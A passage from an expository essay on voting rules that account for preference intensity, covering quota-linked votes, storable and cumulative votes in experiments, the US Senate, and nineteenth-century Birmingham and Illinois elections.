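|---|---|---|---|
| New partner each round | 7% | 97% | 5 |
| New partner each round, quota of 20 strong claims | 86% | 85% | 74 |
| Same partner throughout | 12% | 98% | 10 |
| Same partner, true intensities revealed after each round | 6% | 99% | 5 |
| Same partner, four projects per round | 19% | 92% | 13 |
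| Choice of partner within a group of four | 31% | 94% | 24 |

With 40 decisions, people who were as honest as the quota allowed would score about 87 on this scale, so 74 is a good result. Each of the first two arrangements had only three separate groups, too few for a strong statistical test, but the difference is very large.

Repeated dealings achieved little, and revealing the true intensities did not help. After a single lie, some pairs kept saying "strong". According to the questionnaires, some people overrated their own honesty and punished partners who were at least as honest. Engelmann and Grimm think that pairs also had trouble settling on a shared standard. A written quota removes that problem, but somebody has to set it. In coalition talks, one of their examples, each party would gain by claiming to care strongly about nearly everything to get a larger quota.

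The experiment's design also favored the quota. The quota matched the true odds exactly, and the partners disagreed about every project. A strong claim raised the chance of winning by one half whether the partner said "strong" or "weak", so nobody had to guess where a strong claim would help most.

### Points instead of claims

To set a quota on strong claims, the organisers must know how often people care strongly. Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Qualitative Voting*, proposes a rule that doesn't need this information. It works like storable votes over a fixed list of issues, except that voters know from the start how strongly they feel about each issue and cast all their votes at once. If the votes on an issue tie, the side with more voters wins.

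He gives the example of a religious association with three factions that must take positions on human cloning and on stem cells. The first faction mildly favors both. The second strongly opposes cloning and mildly favors stem-cell use, and the third has the reverse preferences. Majority rule approves both by two to one. If each faction has 100 votes, the first casts 50 for each proposal, and the other two each cast all 100 against the one they oppose. Both proposals then fail by 100 to 50.

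Hortala-Vallve then asks whether any other rule could do better, which Casella had not done for storable votes. He works out a case with two issues, where each voter's intensity on each issue is either high or low, with equal odds and independently across voters and issues. With two voters, no rule does better if it must give people reason to be honest, treat voters and issues alike, and respect unanimous wishes. With three voters, the same holds if the low intensity is less than a third of the high one. If the low intensity is more than half the high one, two mild supporters together have more at stake than one strong opponent, and majority rule is best. Between a third and a half, the opponent has more at stake, but the organisers cannot let every such opponent win and still get honest answers.

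Even under these assumptions, the voters could go wrong. As with storable votes, three voters may all split their votes evenly, which is an equilibrium but only reproduces majority rule. The rule that breaks ties by head count matters too, because majority rule would do better if ties were broken by a coin toss. The voters must also know little about each other. Voters who know they will lose an issue put no votes on it, so the winning side needs only one. The losing side can then win by casting one more vote than that, so there may be no stable set of ballots.

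Hortala-Vallve and Aniol Llorente-Saguer tested the rule in the laboratory. According to Engelmann and Grimm's summary, people mostly voted as the theory predicts when there were two issues. With more issues, they strayed from the equilibrium more often, but total gains stayed close to the equilibrium level. This resembles the storable-votes result, in which using crude thresholds barely reduced the students' gains.

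### When the quota does not fit

If the organisers get the expected frequencies wrong, adding decisions does not correct the error. Suppose Anna cares strongly about 30 percent of decisions and the quota is 50 percent. In every 100 decisions, she then marks "strong" on 20 that she cares only weakly about, however many decisions there are. Small mistakes in the quota do limited damage, however. Ball and Kattwinkel consider a regulator who sets a doctor quotas for three medicines. If the quota understates the need for one of them by one percentage point, fewer than 2 percent of patients get the wrong medicine when the number of patients is large. Errors can also arise because there are few patients. With 200 patients and a correct quota, they calculate that the expected share who get the wrong medicine is at most 10 percent.

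With more than two levels of intensity, one mismatch between a voter's true intensities and the quota can lead to several false reports. A voter with one more "high" case than the quota allows and one fewer "low" case than it requires will call a high case "medium" and then has to call a medium case "low". Ball and Kattwinkel call this a "cascade of lies".

The quota makes one of the guesses voters normally face easier, because Anna knows that Ben must keep to his quota whatever she believes about his preferences. Ball and Kattwinkel prove that there is then an equilibrium, close to the desired outcome, in which voters' reports do not depend on their beliefs about each other's preferences. But this requires the decisions to look alike beforehand. Suppose that Anna cares strongly about the school and weakly about the park, and thinks Ben has a one-in-five chance of opposing her on the school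 and a four-in-five chance on the park. Marking the school as strong gains her, on average, half of one fifth of 60 points, or 6. Marking the park as strong gains her half of four fifths of 30, or 12. She therefore marks the park, and her ballot misstates what she cares about, as the quadratic voter's did when the library vote looked close.

Linking also works only if each person cares more about some decisions than others. If everyone cared strongly either about all ten decisions or about none, they would have to place their five strong marks arbitrarily, and the result would be no better than tossing coins. *Prior-Free Delegation* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about a principal who leaves several decisions to a better-informed agent. Linking the decisions brings no gain if the principal has no idea how their circumstances are related.

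Some voters also care far more or far less than average. Suppose Anna cares strongly about all ten decisions, and Ben disagrees with her on five of them, the average number. She marks five at random and can expect to win 2.5 of the five disputes. Someone who cares weakly about everything can also expect to win 2.5, and so can someone with five strong and five weak cases, who wins the disputes that matter more. If everybody reported honestly without a quota, Anna would win 3.75 and the voter who cares weakly about everything would win 1.25. Anna gets 75 points less with the quota than she would in that ideal case, but she does no worse than under separate votes with coin tosses. Hortala-Vallve shows that qualitative voting also has to treat such people alike, because if those who care strongly about everything got a better deal, those who care weakly would claim to care strongly.

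When chance alone sets intensities, Anna's situation arises about once in a thousand ballots of ten. But if she is a tenant in a town that keeps voting on housing, she will have too many strong cases every time, and linking more decisions will not help her. Voters with few strong cases have claims to spare. If they must fill a quota, they use the spare claims on decisions they care little about, and may defeat someone who cares more. Jackson and Sonnenschein suggest letting such voters hand their spare claims to the organisers, who would put them where they clash least with the other person's real claims.

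Jackson and Sonnenschein's only remedy for people who have more strong cases than the quota allows is to let them withdraw. In their bargaining example, a seller who values all 500 of her goods highly would lose by taking part, because the quota makes her report low values for some and sell them too cheaply. Anyone may therefore withdraw after seeing the results, which cancels all the trades. Two traders could accept this rule because withdrawals would be rare, but in a town vote it would let one dissatisfied resident cancel every decision on the ballot.

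## Majority against minority: groups that must spread their votes together

In the storable-votes experiments, the computer drew each member's yes or no anew for each proposal, so members who disagreed on one proposal often agreed on another. In some committees the sides never change. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) studies a majority that favors every proposal and a minority that opposes every one. Under majority rule the minority never wins. A veto or a supermajority requirement would not help, because it would block everything, and the minority cannot trade votes with a majority that already wins every time. A vote budget gives the minority a chance, but each group must then guess how the other will spread its votes.

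### Hide and seek

Suppose a five-member council must decide on a park, a school, a library and a bus line. Carla, David and Emma favor all four, while Anna and Ben oppose all four. Each member has four votes, so the majority holds twelve and the minority eight. A coin toss settles ties.

If the majority casts three votes on each issue, Anna and Ben can cast four against the park and four against the school and defeat both. If the majority expects this, it can cast five votes each for the park and the school and one each for the library and the bus line, and win everything. Anna and Ben should then switch to the library and the bus line, and the two groups can keep adjusting forever. Either group does badly if the other knows its plan. If the majority knows the minority's plan, it can win all four issues by casting one more vote than the minority on each, which takes eight plus four votes,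 exactly the twelve it has. If the minority knows the majority's plan, it can win the two issues where the majority cast the fewest votes. The majority has at most six votes on those two issues combined, so the minority's eight are enough to beat it by one on each.

Game theorists call this a Colonel Blotto game, after a problem that the mathematician Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two commanders secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. The best plan is to choose a division at random, using odds that Sergiu Hart worked out for whole numbers of soldiers. The council's majority could cast three votes on every issue a third of the time. The rest of the time, it could cast five on each of two randomly chosen issues and one on each of the other two. Each issue then has an equal chance of getting one, three or five majority votes.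 Each vote that the minority puts on an issue, up to six, raises its chance of winning there by exactly one sixth. However it divides its eight votes, the minority therefore wins at most eight sixths of an issue on average, or a third of the four issues. Anna and Ben can guarantee themselves that average by picking two issues at random, then casting four votes on each a third of the time, and otherwise six on one and two on the other.

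### Members who choose alone

These odds assume that each group acts as one person, or at least that its members share the result of the same dice. Casella, Laslier and Macé ask what happens if the members of each group want the same outcomes but cannot talk to each other. In the council there is then an equilibrium in which every majority member casts one vote on each issue, and Anna and Ben each cast two votes on each of two randomly chosen issues. The majority has three votes on every issue, so the minority wins an issue only when Anna and Ben both choose it, which happens a quarter of the time. If Anna and Ben could agree on two issues, they would win both. Because they can't, the majority can safely follow a completely predictable plan.

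Coordination on both sides would therefore raise the minority's share from a quarter to a third. But with one member against two, or two against four, the predicted share is a quarter with or without coordination. In larger committees, the minority may even do better if nobody can coordinate. Suppose a minority of four faces a majority of five over three issues, and each member has three votes. In one equilibrium, the minority puts six votes on each of two issues and the majority puts all fifteen on the third. No single majority member can overturn a six-vote lead with only three votes, so the minority wins two of the three issues. Casella and colleagues doubt that people would reach this equilibrium, since the two groups would somehow have to agree on which group gets which issues.

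The minority can also do reasonably well without finding an equilibrium. Casella and colleagues prove that it sometimes wins if each member puts their votes on few enough issues, chosen at random. This holds even if the majority coordinates perfectly against them, as long as the minority has at least as many votes in total as the majority has members. With six members against ten, four issues and four votes each, minority members who put all their votes on one random issue win at least 14 percent of the time, and 21 percent of the time against a majority that scatters its votes at random.

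### Balls and urns

Casella and colleagues tested this on 135 Columbia University students in 2015. In each committee, a minority of one faced a majority of two, or a minority of two faced a majority of three or four. Each student put four balls into four urns and earned 100 points for every urn in which their own color had the most balls. The students chose alone for ten rounds, and for ten more they had two minutes before each round to exchange messages with their own side. They kept their color throughout, but the computer formed new committees every round.

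Without messages, the minority won 26 percent of the urns when one member faced two, 33 percent when two faced three, and 24 percent when two faced four. The prediction was 25 percent in each case, and the 33 percent result was not significantly different from it. Messages made very little difference, although the students used them eagerly and 84 percent of the exchanges ended in an explicit agreement. In committees of two against one, the majority put two balls in every urn in 65 percent of rounds with messages and 13 percent without, but its earnings barely changed. One majority group of three agreed to spread its balls evenly because "orange members not smart enough to do 2 urns 4 balls," but the two orange members did that and won both urns.

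In every group, at least four in ten of the students' individual choices differed from the equilibrium. Majority members wavered between covering every urn and trying to guess where the minority would put its balls. But only seven of the 48 minority students ever put balls into more than two urns, and no urn received noticeably more balls than the others.

To measure how predictable the students were, Casella and colleagues calculated how well a perfectly coordinated majority could have done if it had known how often the minority chose each allocation. The minority would still have won between 16 and 28 percent of the urns, depending on the version. So individuals who choose alone can do about as well as the theory predicts, because they mostly err in how many balls to put in each urn, which matters little if the other side can't guess which urns they chose. However, the experiment made the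 students harder to predict than members of a real council would be, because committees changed every round and nobody could learn a particular opponent's habits.

### Groups that care more about some issues

Every urn was worth the same, so these students' votes could not show how much they cared. For the same reason, the minority's victories did not raise total earnings. Casella and colleagues defend such victories as fair. A second argument for helping a permanent minority is that it sometimes has more at stake.

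Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give the example of 55 citizens who favor three proposals and 45 who oppose them.

| Proposal | Intensity of each supporter | Intensity of each opponent | Total for the 55 | Total for the 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 165 | 45 |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 110 | 90 |
| Third | 1 | 3 | 55 | 135 |

Majority rule passes all three, although the opponents have far more at stake on the third. Now suppose everyone has six votes and spreads them in proportion to intensity. The vote totals then match those in the table, and the minority wins only the third proposal, as it should. But if the minority can predict the majority's votes, it can use its 270 votes to cast 111 against the second proposal and 56 against the third, defeating both, although the majority has more at stake on the second. The majority would then have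 to make its votes hard to predict too, and the totals would no longer match the stakes.

If each side's intensities are private, the other side cannot make this prediction. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman tested that case on 167 students at Caltech, UCLA and Princeton. In all but one session, a majority of three students and a minority of two voted on two proposals in a row. Votes and intensities worked as in the first storable-votes experiment, except that students never changed sides. In some sessions each member had a separate intensity, while in others all members of a group shared one.

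When members of a group share the same intensity, in equilibrium the two minority members cast a total of two votes on the first proposal if their intensity is below 50 and six if it is above. The three majority members cast a total of five votes if their intensity is below 50 and seven if it is above. The minority therefore wins when its intensity is above 50 and the majority's is below 50, which happens a quarter of the time. The next table compares these predictions with the results. The rows on victories and earnings cover committees of three against two, and the last two rows cover all sessions.

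| | Separate intensities | Shared intensities |
|---|---|---|
| Minority victories, predicted | 19% | 25% |
| Minority victories, observed | about 15% | 22 to 26% |
| Minority member's earnings as a share of a majority member's, predicted | 26% | 38.5% |
| Same share, observed | 16 to 20% | 32 to 44% |
| Change in realised share of surplus compared with majority rule, predicted | −9 points | +7 points |
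| Same change, observed | −10 points | +2 points |

The minority mostly won the decisions it should have won. With shared intensities, the expected realised share of surplus under majority rule is 53 percent. If the minority had won a quarter of the decisions regardless of intensity, the share would have fallen to about 26 percent, but it rose slightly. With separate intensities, winning 15 percent of decisions at random would have lowered the share by about 22 points. It fell by 10 points, so in that version the minority's gains did leave the students as a whole worse off.

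Casella and colleagues explain in a footnote why shared priorities matter for larger electorates. If how strongly each person feels is independent of how strongly others feel, two large groups will have nearly the same average intensity, and the larger group will almost always have more at stake in total. So total welfare can justify a win for a large minority only if its members tend to care about the same things.

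Minority students were also more careful than majority students, who had less to lose from mistakes. With shared intensities, a minority member who always used one extra vote on each proposal could expect to lose 50 percent of their equilibrium earnings, compared with 8 percent for a majority member.

Casella and colleagues also ran versions with shared intensities in which group members could exchange messages, or one student voted for the whole group. Messages made the groups more consistent, and all the minority groups that used them cast more votes when they cared more, with fewer than 10 percent exceptions. But neither version beat majority rule as it should have. The sessions with a single representative did worst, mainly because seven of the sixteen students in one session voted almost at random. A representative also had more votes to divide and more ways to go wrong. Students who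 chose alone often produced uneven group totals, but the errors were small because each student cast more votes when they cared more.

### When a group's votes show what its members care about

In the 2008 experiment, the minority concentrated its votes on the issues it cared about most. Because preferences were private, the majority could not predict which issues those would be, so nobody had to choose issues at random. If the majority knows that Anna and Ben care most about the school, it can concentrate its own votes there. Anna and Ben must then sometimes concentrate on the library instead, and when they do, their votes will not reflect their priorities. If they care equally about every issue, as the students with the urns did, six votes on one issue and two on another show only that the minority is small and needs to concentrate its votes.

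Even when only the voter knows how much they care about each issue, the same ballot can mean different things coming from the majority and from the minority. Casella, Turban and Wawro (2014), in *Storable Votes and Judicial Nominations in the U.S. Senate*, work out a case with three members against two, two issues and two votes each. In equilibrium, a minority member puts both votes on one issue if they care at least 1.36 times as much about it as about the other. For a majority member the ratio is only 1.05. Two votes on one issue therefore reveal more about a voter's priorities if the voter belongs to the minority.

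Coordination can make individual ballots less informative about how much voters care, and the group's total more informative. In the shared-intensity equilibrium, three majority members who care equally little about the first proposal must cast five votes between them, so one casts a single vote and the other two cast two each. Their ballots differ even though their preferences don't, but the total of five shows that the group's intensity is below average. If a leader assigns the votes, as party organisers did in real cumulative elections, the ballots reflect the members' priorities only if the leader's plan does.

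### Rules that no coalition can manipulate

In *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms*, Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) show that, under strict conditions, even a better rule could not measure intensity when groups coordinate. They consider a group that decides whether to build something and pays for it with members' contributions. Under a rule, members report what the project is worth to them, and their reports determine whether it is built and how much each person pays.

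They give an example in which a project costs $4 per person and is worth $0, $3 or $10 to each. With ten people, it should go ahead if their valuations add up to at least $40. Suppose seven people value it at $3 and three at $10, for a total of $51. Under a payment scheme called the Clarke-Groves mechanism, honesty is always best for a person acting alone. If everyone is honest here, the project goes ahead and each person pays $4, so the seven lose $1 each. If only one of them said $0, the total would still be $48 and the project would go ahead. If all seven say $0, the total drops to $30, the project fails and nobody pays, which leaves each of the seven $1 better off than if they had all been honest.

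Bierbrauer and Hellwig require a rule to treat everyone alike and to make honest reporting each person's best choice, whatever people believe about one another. They also require that no group can gain by agreeing on false reports, unless its members would break the agreement. They prove that everyone must then pay the same amount, which can depend only on whether the project goes ahead. The decision can depend only on how many people gain from the project after paying. In the example, the rule must treat a person who values the project at $3 like one who values it at $0, since both lose at a price of $4.

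The result still allows intensity to have some influence. The required number of supporters need not be a majority, so an organiser who already knows that supporters usually care strongly can set a lower threshold. Or the organiser could charge everyone $1.10 if the project fails. People who value it at $3 would then support it, because they would rather lose $1 with the project than $1.10 without it. But whenever the project failed, everyone would pay $1.10 and get nothing. Bierbrauer and Hellwig reach the same conclusion about counting heads in a companion paper on large populations, with a weaker condition on coalitions.

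They mention storable votes as one proposal for taking intensity into account, and argue that the usual complaint that voting ignores intensity loses its force if a rule must meet their conditions. Their theorem is about a single project that people pay for, so it does not directly cover a vote budget spread over several issues. Storable votes also fail the condition on beliefs, for the same reason that Hylland's theorem does not cover them. The theorem is still a warning that a rule that responds to intensity has to rely on people's beliefs being reasonable, or on groups not organising against it. Under quadratic voting, groups have another reason to organise, since the same number of votes costs less when more people share them out. The student groups that exchanged messages did little damage, but all their members wanted the same outcomes, and no group could do better by making the rule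 fail.

### Confirming judges in the US Senate

Casella, Turban and Wawro propose storable votes for a body with two permanent, well-organised sides. Until November 2013, a minority in the US Senate could block a president's nominee to a federal court by refusing to end debate. The majority then allowed a simple majority to end debate on any judicial nominee below the Supreme Court.

Under the proposal, the Senate would vote on nominees in batches, for example five candidates for the circuit courts twice a year. Each senator would get as many votes as there were nominees and could cast any number of them for or against each nominee. Senators would vote privately, and the Senate would publish their votes afterwards. A nominee with more votes for than against would be confirmed, and the president could not resubmit a rejected nominee. Unlike candidates under cumulative voting, the nominees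 would not compete with each other, so a minority that put all its votes on one nominee could still lose.

With five nominees and five votes per senator, a majority of 55 senators has 275 votes and a minority of 45 has 225. If the majority spread its votes evenly, it would cast 55 for each nominee, and a perfectly coordinated minority could block four of them by casting 56 votes against each.

Casella and colleagues could not solve the full game, so they simulated it. They gave senators seven rules of thumb, ranging from casting one vote on each nominee to casting all five on the nominee they cared about most. Each party used the rule that worked best for it given the other party's rule. The results depended on how closely senators' priorities matched. The next table shows this as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical priorities.

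| Correlation within each party | Correlation between parties | Nominees blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 30% |

The minority does best when its members agree on whom to oppose and the majority cares about other nominees. Casella and colleagues consider the third row the most realistic. In that case, storable votes also produce higher total welfare than majority rule, because the minority wins mostly where it cares more. The advantage disappears when the two parties' priorities match almost as closely as those of senators within each party. With a majority of only 51 senators, the minority would block 47 percent of nominees.

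The president could also choose the nominees strategically. For a president from the majority party, the best list in the simulations has four nominees whom the majority strongly supports and the minority only mildly opposes, plus a decoy whom the minority strongly opposes and the majority hardly cares about. The minority uses its votes against the decoy and blocks only that nominee. Its votes accurately show which nominee it dislikes most, but the president has chosen the list so that the majority loses little when that nominee is blocked. A president from the minority party would use two decoys and get the other three nominees through. Casella and colleagues point out that decoys work only if the remaining nominees are fairly uncontroversial, which would discourage presidents from filling the list with extreme candidates.

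The simulations assume that senators always cast more votes on nominees they care more about, and that everyone in a party follows the same rule. So they cannot show whether party leaders would tell senators to vote against their own priorities to surprise the other side. Leaders are most likely to do this when each party knows which nominees the other cares about, and the long debates before a vote can reveal that. The estimate that about a third of nominees would be blocked therefore applies to parties that vote sincerely.

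Casella and colleagues acknowledge that the Senate might never adopt such an unorthodox procedure. They hope that the majority will regret its rule change once it expects to become the minority. They note that in 1975 senators reversed a similar change for legislation within a few days.

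## Party leaders and the cumulative vote: Birmingham and Illinois

The Senate simulations assume that senators follow their own priorities, but parties in real elections under cumulative voting usually wanted more control over how votes were cast. Voters in England and Wales used the method to choose school boards from 1870 until Parliament abolished the boards in 1902, and voters in Illinois used it to choose the lower house of their state legislature until 1980. In both places, party leaders had to decide how many candidates to run. A party's supporters have a fixed number of votes, so each extra candidate leaves fewer votes for the rest, and a party that runs too many can lose to a smaller party that runs fewer.

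### Leaving out the favorite

Birmingham's Liberals had already practised under a related rule. At the general election of 1868 the town had three seats in Parliament, but each elector had only two votes, which gave the weaker party a chance at the third seat. About seven in ten voters were Liberals. Cawood (2020) explains in *Birmingham, the 'Caucus' and the 1868 general election* that one of their three candidates, John Bright, was too popular. If every Liberal voted for him, George Dixon and Philip Muntz would have to share the second votes, and one of them might get too few to win.

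William Harris, the secretary of the Birmingham Liberal Association, divided the town into three areas. He told Liberals in one area to vote for Bright and Dixon, in another for Bright and Muntz, and in the third for Dixon and Muntz. On polling day the *Birmingham Daily Post* carried the message "vote as you are told". Voters still had to declare their choices aloud to a clerk, so nobody could disobey in secret. Dixon got 15,098 votes, Muntz 14,614 and Bright 14,601, while the stronger of the two Conservatives got 8,700. Because Harris had told Liberals how to vote, Bright's third place is not evidence that voters liked him least of the three.

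### Fifteen candidates for fifteen seats

The Elementary Education Act of 1870 let towns elect boards to provide schools where the churches had not provided enough. The London Gazette's *General Regulations for the First Election of School Boards in Boroughs* gave each borough's board five to fifteen members and required the first election within 28 days of the official order. Birmingham's board had fifteen seats, so each voter had fifteen votes. The town's Liberals mostly backed the National Education League, which wanted "unsectarian" schools that favored no church. Their opponents, roughly the town's Conservatives, defended church schools and were called the denominational party. The Catholics ran separately.

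Dixon, by then one of the town's MPs, described the election to the House of Commons on 12 July 1871, when he asked it to abolish cumulative voting for school boards. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said that about 15,000 voters had backed the unsectarian party, 10,000 the denominational party and a little over 3,000 the Catholics. In proportion to their voters, the three groups would have won eight, five and two seats, but they won six, eight and one.

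The Liberals put up fifteen candidates and the denominational party eight. At fifteen votes each, 15,000 Liberal voters have 225,000 votes, or 15,000 per candidate, and 10,000 denominational voters have 150,000, or 18,750 per candidate. All eight denominational candidates and a Catholic whose party had some 45,000 votes could therefore finish ahead of every Liberal, leaving the Liberals six seats. These figures assume that each party split its votes evenly, and the Liberals nearly did. Lord Frederick Cavendish, who spoke against Dixon in the debate, said that the League's candidates had each polled between 13,000 and 16,000.

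The next table shows how the Liberals would have done with different numbers of candidates, given the same voters and the same opposing candidates. It assumes that each party split its votes evenly among its candidates and that the Catholics gave all of theirs to one person.

| Liberal candidates | Votes for each | Liberals elected | Denominational candidates elected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28,125 | 8 | 6 |
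| 9 | 25,000 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 22,500 | 10 | 4 |
| 11 | 20,455 | 11 | 3 |
| 12 | 18,750 | 6 to 12, depending on how ties fell | 2 to 8 |
| 13 | 17,308 | 6 | 8 |
| 15 | 15,000 | 6 | 8 |

The Liberals would have won eleven seats with eleven candidates but only six with thirteen. With thirteen, their votes per candidate would have fallen below 18,750, the point at which all eight denominational candidates overtake them.

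The Liberal leaders ran fifteen candidates because they expected a different turnout. In 1868 about 22,500 people had voted Liberal and 9,000 Conservative, and Dixon said that his party had good reason to expect the same five-to-two majority again. With those numbers, each of the fifteen Liberals would have had 22,500 votes and each of the eight denominational candidates 16,875, so the Liberals would have won every seat on the board. But only 19,000 Liberals voted, and about 4,000 of those supported somebody other than the League's candidates, presumably the Catholics for the most part. The denominational party had 10,000 voters instead of the expected 9,000.

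Running fifteen candidates was risky even on the forecast numbers. If the denominational party had put up five candidates, each would have had 27,000 votes and all five would have won. Before the election, that party had offered the League a deal to avoid a contest, with ten seats for the League and five for itself. Eleven Liberals would have been safe on the forecast numbers whatever the other side did, and the table shows that eleven would also have won on the actual numbers.

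Dixon said that the skilful men who had managed the 1868 election advised running fifteen candidates. Their success may have misled them. In 1868 each Liberal had two votes to share among three candidates, an average of two-thirds of a vote each, and a Conservative could give any one candidate at most one vote. A party that divided its votes evenly was therefore sure of all three seats with just over 60 percent of the voters. In 1870 a voter could give one candidate all fifteen votes, so a party needed more than fifteen-sixteenths of the voters, or about 94 percent, to be sure of all fifteen seats.

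### A confusing system or a greedy party

Dixon blamed the system. He said that poorer voters, who were mostly Liberals, did not understand it, and that people who couldn't read had little chance of filling in a paper with 30 names. Officials left the papers at voters' houses, and party agents soon followed. A working man might come home to find that his wife had let an agent fill in his paper, and many such men could not get a replacement. Dixon also thought the system had turned a choice of school managers into a contest between churches.

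Cavendish replied that more than 29,000 people had voted for the school board, compared with 30,000 in the parliamentary election. Dixon interrupted to say that the electorate had grown since then. Cavendish also pointed to the League candidates' even totals as proof that the party had organised well and wasted few votes.

The even totals don't show how many voters understood the rule, because a Liberal who had never heard of cumulative voting would also have given one vote to each of the fifteen candidates. They do show that confusion did not cost the Liberals seats by scattering their votes, since the party needed its supporters to vote this way. Confusion could have hurt the party only by keeping people away or leading them to spoil their ballots. With fifteen candidates, the Liberals needed more than 18,750 voters to overtake their opponents, at least 3,750 more than they had. Excluding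 the 4,000 who voted for others, they fell 3,500 voters short of the forecast, so even recovering all 3,500 would not have been enough.

How strongly people felt probably mattered here, although it had little to do with how they spread their votes. Dixon said that his opponents had brought "all the religious ardour which it was possible to evoke" to bear on the election, with the parishes doing the organising. People who cared strongly about church schools were more likely to vote. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021) similarly found that cumulative voting raised the minority's turnout relative to the majority's in a laboratory election where voting was costly.

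Others in the Commons thought the Liberals had been greedy. Henry Winterbotham, who spoke for the government and supported the League, called the rebuke to his Birmingham friends "thoroughly well deserved". A member who spoke about Leeds admitted that the Liberals there had also tried to win more seats than was wise, and had won eight of the fifteen. Dixon answered that his opponents had been greedier, because by their own reckoning they were entitled to five seats but had put up eight candidates.

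He had a point, because with 10,000 voters out of about 28,000, the denominational party could be sure of only five seats, and running eight candidates could have cost it one. If the Liberals had put up ten candidates, eight denominational candidates would have won four seats, while five would have won all five. Both parties ran too many candidates, the Liberals by more. The Commons voted Dixon's bill down, mainly because most speakers thought a board drawn entirely from one party would be worse than one that overrepresented the smaller party.

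Birmingham voted again in 1873. This time the Liberals put up eight candidates, and all eight won. The Spectator took the result as a sign of weakness, since the "Secularists" had only just won a majority in their own stronghold. In a letter the magazine published as *Birmingham School-Board Election*, a resident replied that the eight had come top of the poll and that the party could not have won more seats, because only eight had stood. About 63 percent of the electorate had voted, a high turnout for a school board election.

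Eight was also the cautious choice. In *On Methods of Electing Representatives*, a paper he read to the Statistical Society in 1881, Henry Droop calculated how many votes make a candidate safe however the other side divides its own. The number is the first whole number above the total number of votes divided by one more than the number of seats. With the 1870 turnout that is 26,251, so 225,000 votes are enough to make eight candidates safe. A party that nominates only its safe number will win that many seats whether its supporters are passionate or indifferent, provided that they vote and follow instructions.

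### Voters left to themselves

Droop thought that a group could count on its fair share of seats only if its leaders knew its strength, put up no more candidates than it could elect, and got their supporters to divide their votes equally among them. Equal division is awkward with fifteen votes and eight candidates. Each voter can give two votes each to seven candidates and one to the eighth, but the party must then make sure that different voters give the single vote to different candidates. Droop proposed giving every voter twelve votes regardless of the number of seats, because twelve divides evenly among two, three, four or six candidates.

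In London the party organisations were weak and took little part in school board elections, so most voters had to choose for themselves, and many plumped. Droop lists seven London contests between 1870 and 1879 in which plumpers made up between 50 and 66 percent of all votes. He chose these contests to illustrate the habit, so the average was probably lower. But he also found that more than half the voters plumped in an 1873 election in the Cape Colony, which had used the cumulative vote for nineteen years.

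A voter who plumps for an independent candidate without instructions from a party is probably showing whom they care about most. But Droop thought that even these votes depended on beliefs about how other people would vote. A popular candidate's supporters might think he was sure to win and use their votes to elect a like-minded colleague. In Tower Hamlets a Mr. Pearce came second in 1870, lost in 1873 with under 9 percent of the votes, and came first in 1876 with 24 percent. In Hackney Sir Charles Reed came first in 1870 and 1876 with twice the votes he needed, but took the last seat in 1873. If Droop was right, these men's supporters may have cared about them just as much in 1873 and voted for others because they thought the two men would win anyway. But he had no direct evidence of this, and Pearce and Reed may have been less popular that year.

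Voters who guessed wrongly in the other direction wasted votes on candidates who did not need them. The Spectator reported that in Manchester in 1870 the Catholic Canon Poole received 54,000 votes, while Lydia Becker won the ninth of fifteen seats with 15,249. Poole's votes could have given three candidates 18,000 each. Cavendish had told the Commons that voting in Manchester was efficient because the winners had received 330,000 of the 399,000 votes, but that total includes the votes Poole did not need. In London, according to Dixon, Elizabeth Garrett got about twice as many votes as she needed to win.

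Parties could also put up too few candidates, as the Conservatives did in Oxford, which elected six members. Their three candidates won more than 5,000 votes each. An independent, Miss Smith, came more than 1,500 votes behind them, and two Liberals took the last two seats with fewer than 2,000 each. The Conservatives could have won five seats by running five candidates with 3,000 votes each. The Liberals were supposed to have a large majority in the town, and the Spectator blamed their defeat on bad organisation. But poor division of the votes cannot have been their main problem, since their four candidates had fewer than 8,000 votes between them, against more than 15,000 for the Conservatives. Many Liberals must have stayed at home or voted for someone else.

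Until recently, historians had to rely on scattered cases like these, because nobody kept a central record of the results. Ed Green, a doctoral student, has collected more than 2,500 results from local newspapers. In *School Board Elections in England and Wales, 1870–1902* (2026), Green argues that cumulative voting forced candidates and the emerging parties to adjust their strategies, which pushed them to organise and campaign in ways that later shaped parliamentary elections. According to his research profile at Queen Mary University of London, the system "particularly favoured organised minorities".

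On one ballot paper that Green found in the archives, from Feltham's last school board election in 1901, a voter wrote a 4 beside one name and a 1 beside another. The voter may have liked the first candidate four times as much, thought the second was nearly sure of a seat, or followed a party card.

Droop was sure that if Britain used cumulative voting for Parliament, parties would build organisations that knew roughly how each elector would vote, and electors would learn that "implicit obedience" won their side the most seats. Illinois had by then been using cumulative voting for nearly a decade.

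### How many to nominate in Illinois

Illinois adopted cumulative voting in 1870 to reduce a regional divide. After the Civil War, Republicans held nearly all the seats in the north and Democrats held most in the south. Joseph Medill, the owner of the *Chicago Tribune*, chaired the committee that proposed districts with three seats and three votes per voter. According to Illinois Issues' *History of cumulative voting, 1870-1970*, he promised in his report that "arming the voter with the three shooter" would do more than anything else to end the packing of party conventions. Voters could also split their votes equally between two candidates, giving each one and a half.

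In the first election under the new rule, all but one of the 51 districts elected members of both parties. Party managers, whom Medill had hoped to weaken, now had to decide how many candidates to nominate. Suppose a district has 100 voters with three votes each, and 58 of them support the majority party and 42 the minority. If the majority nominates three candidates and splits its 174 votes evenly, each gets 58. If the minority nominates two and splits its 126 votes evenly, each gets 63. Both minority candidates then win, and the majority party gets only one of the three seats.

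The next table shows how many seats the majority wins in this district for each combination of nominees, assuming that both parties divide their votes evenly. It leaves out the case where the majority nominates only one candidate, since it could then win at most one seat.

| | Minority nominates 1 | Minority nominates 2 | Minority nominates 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority nominates 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
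| Majority nominates 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

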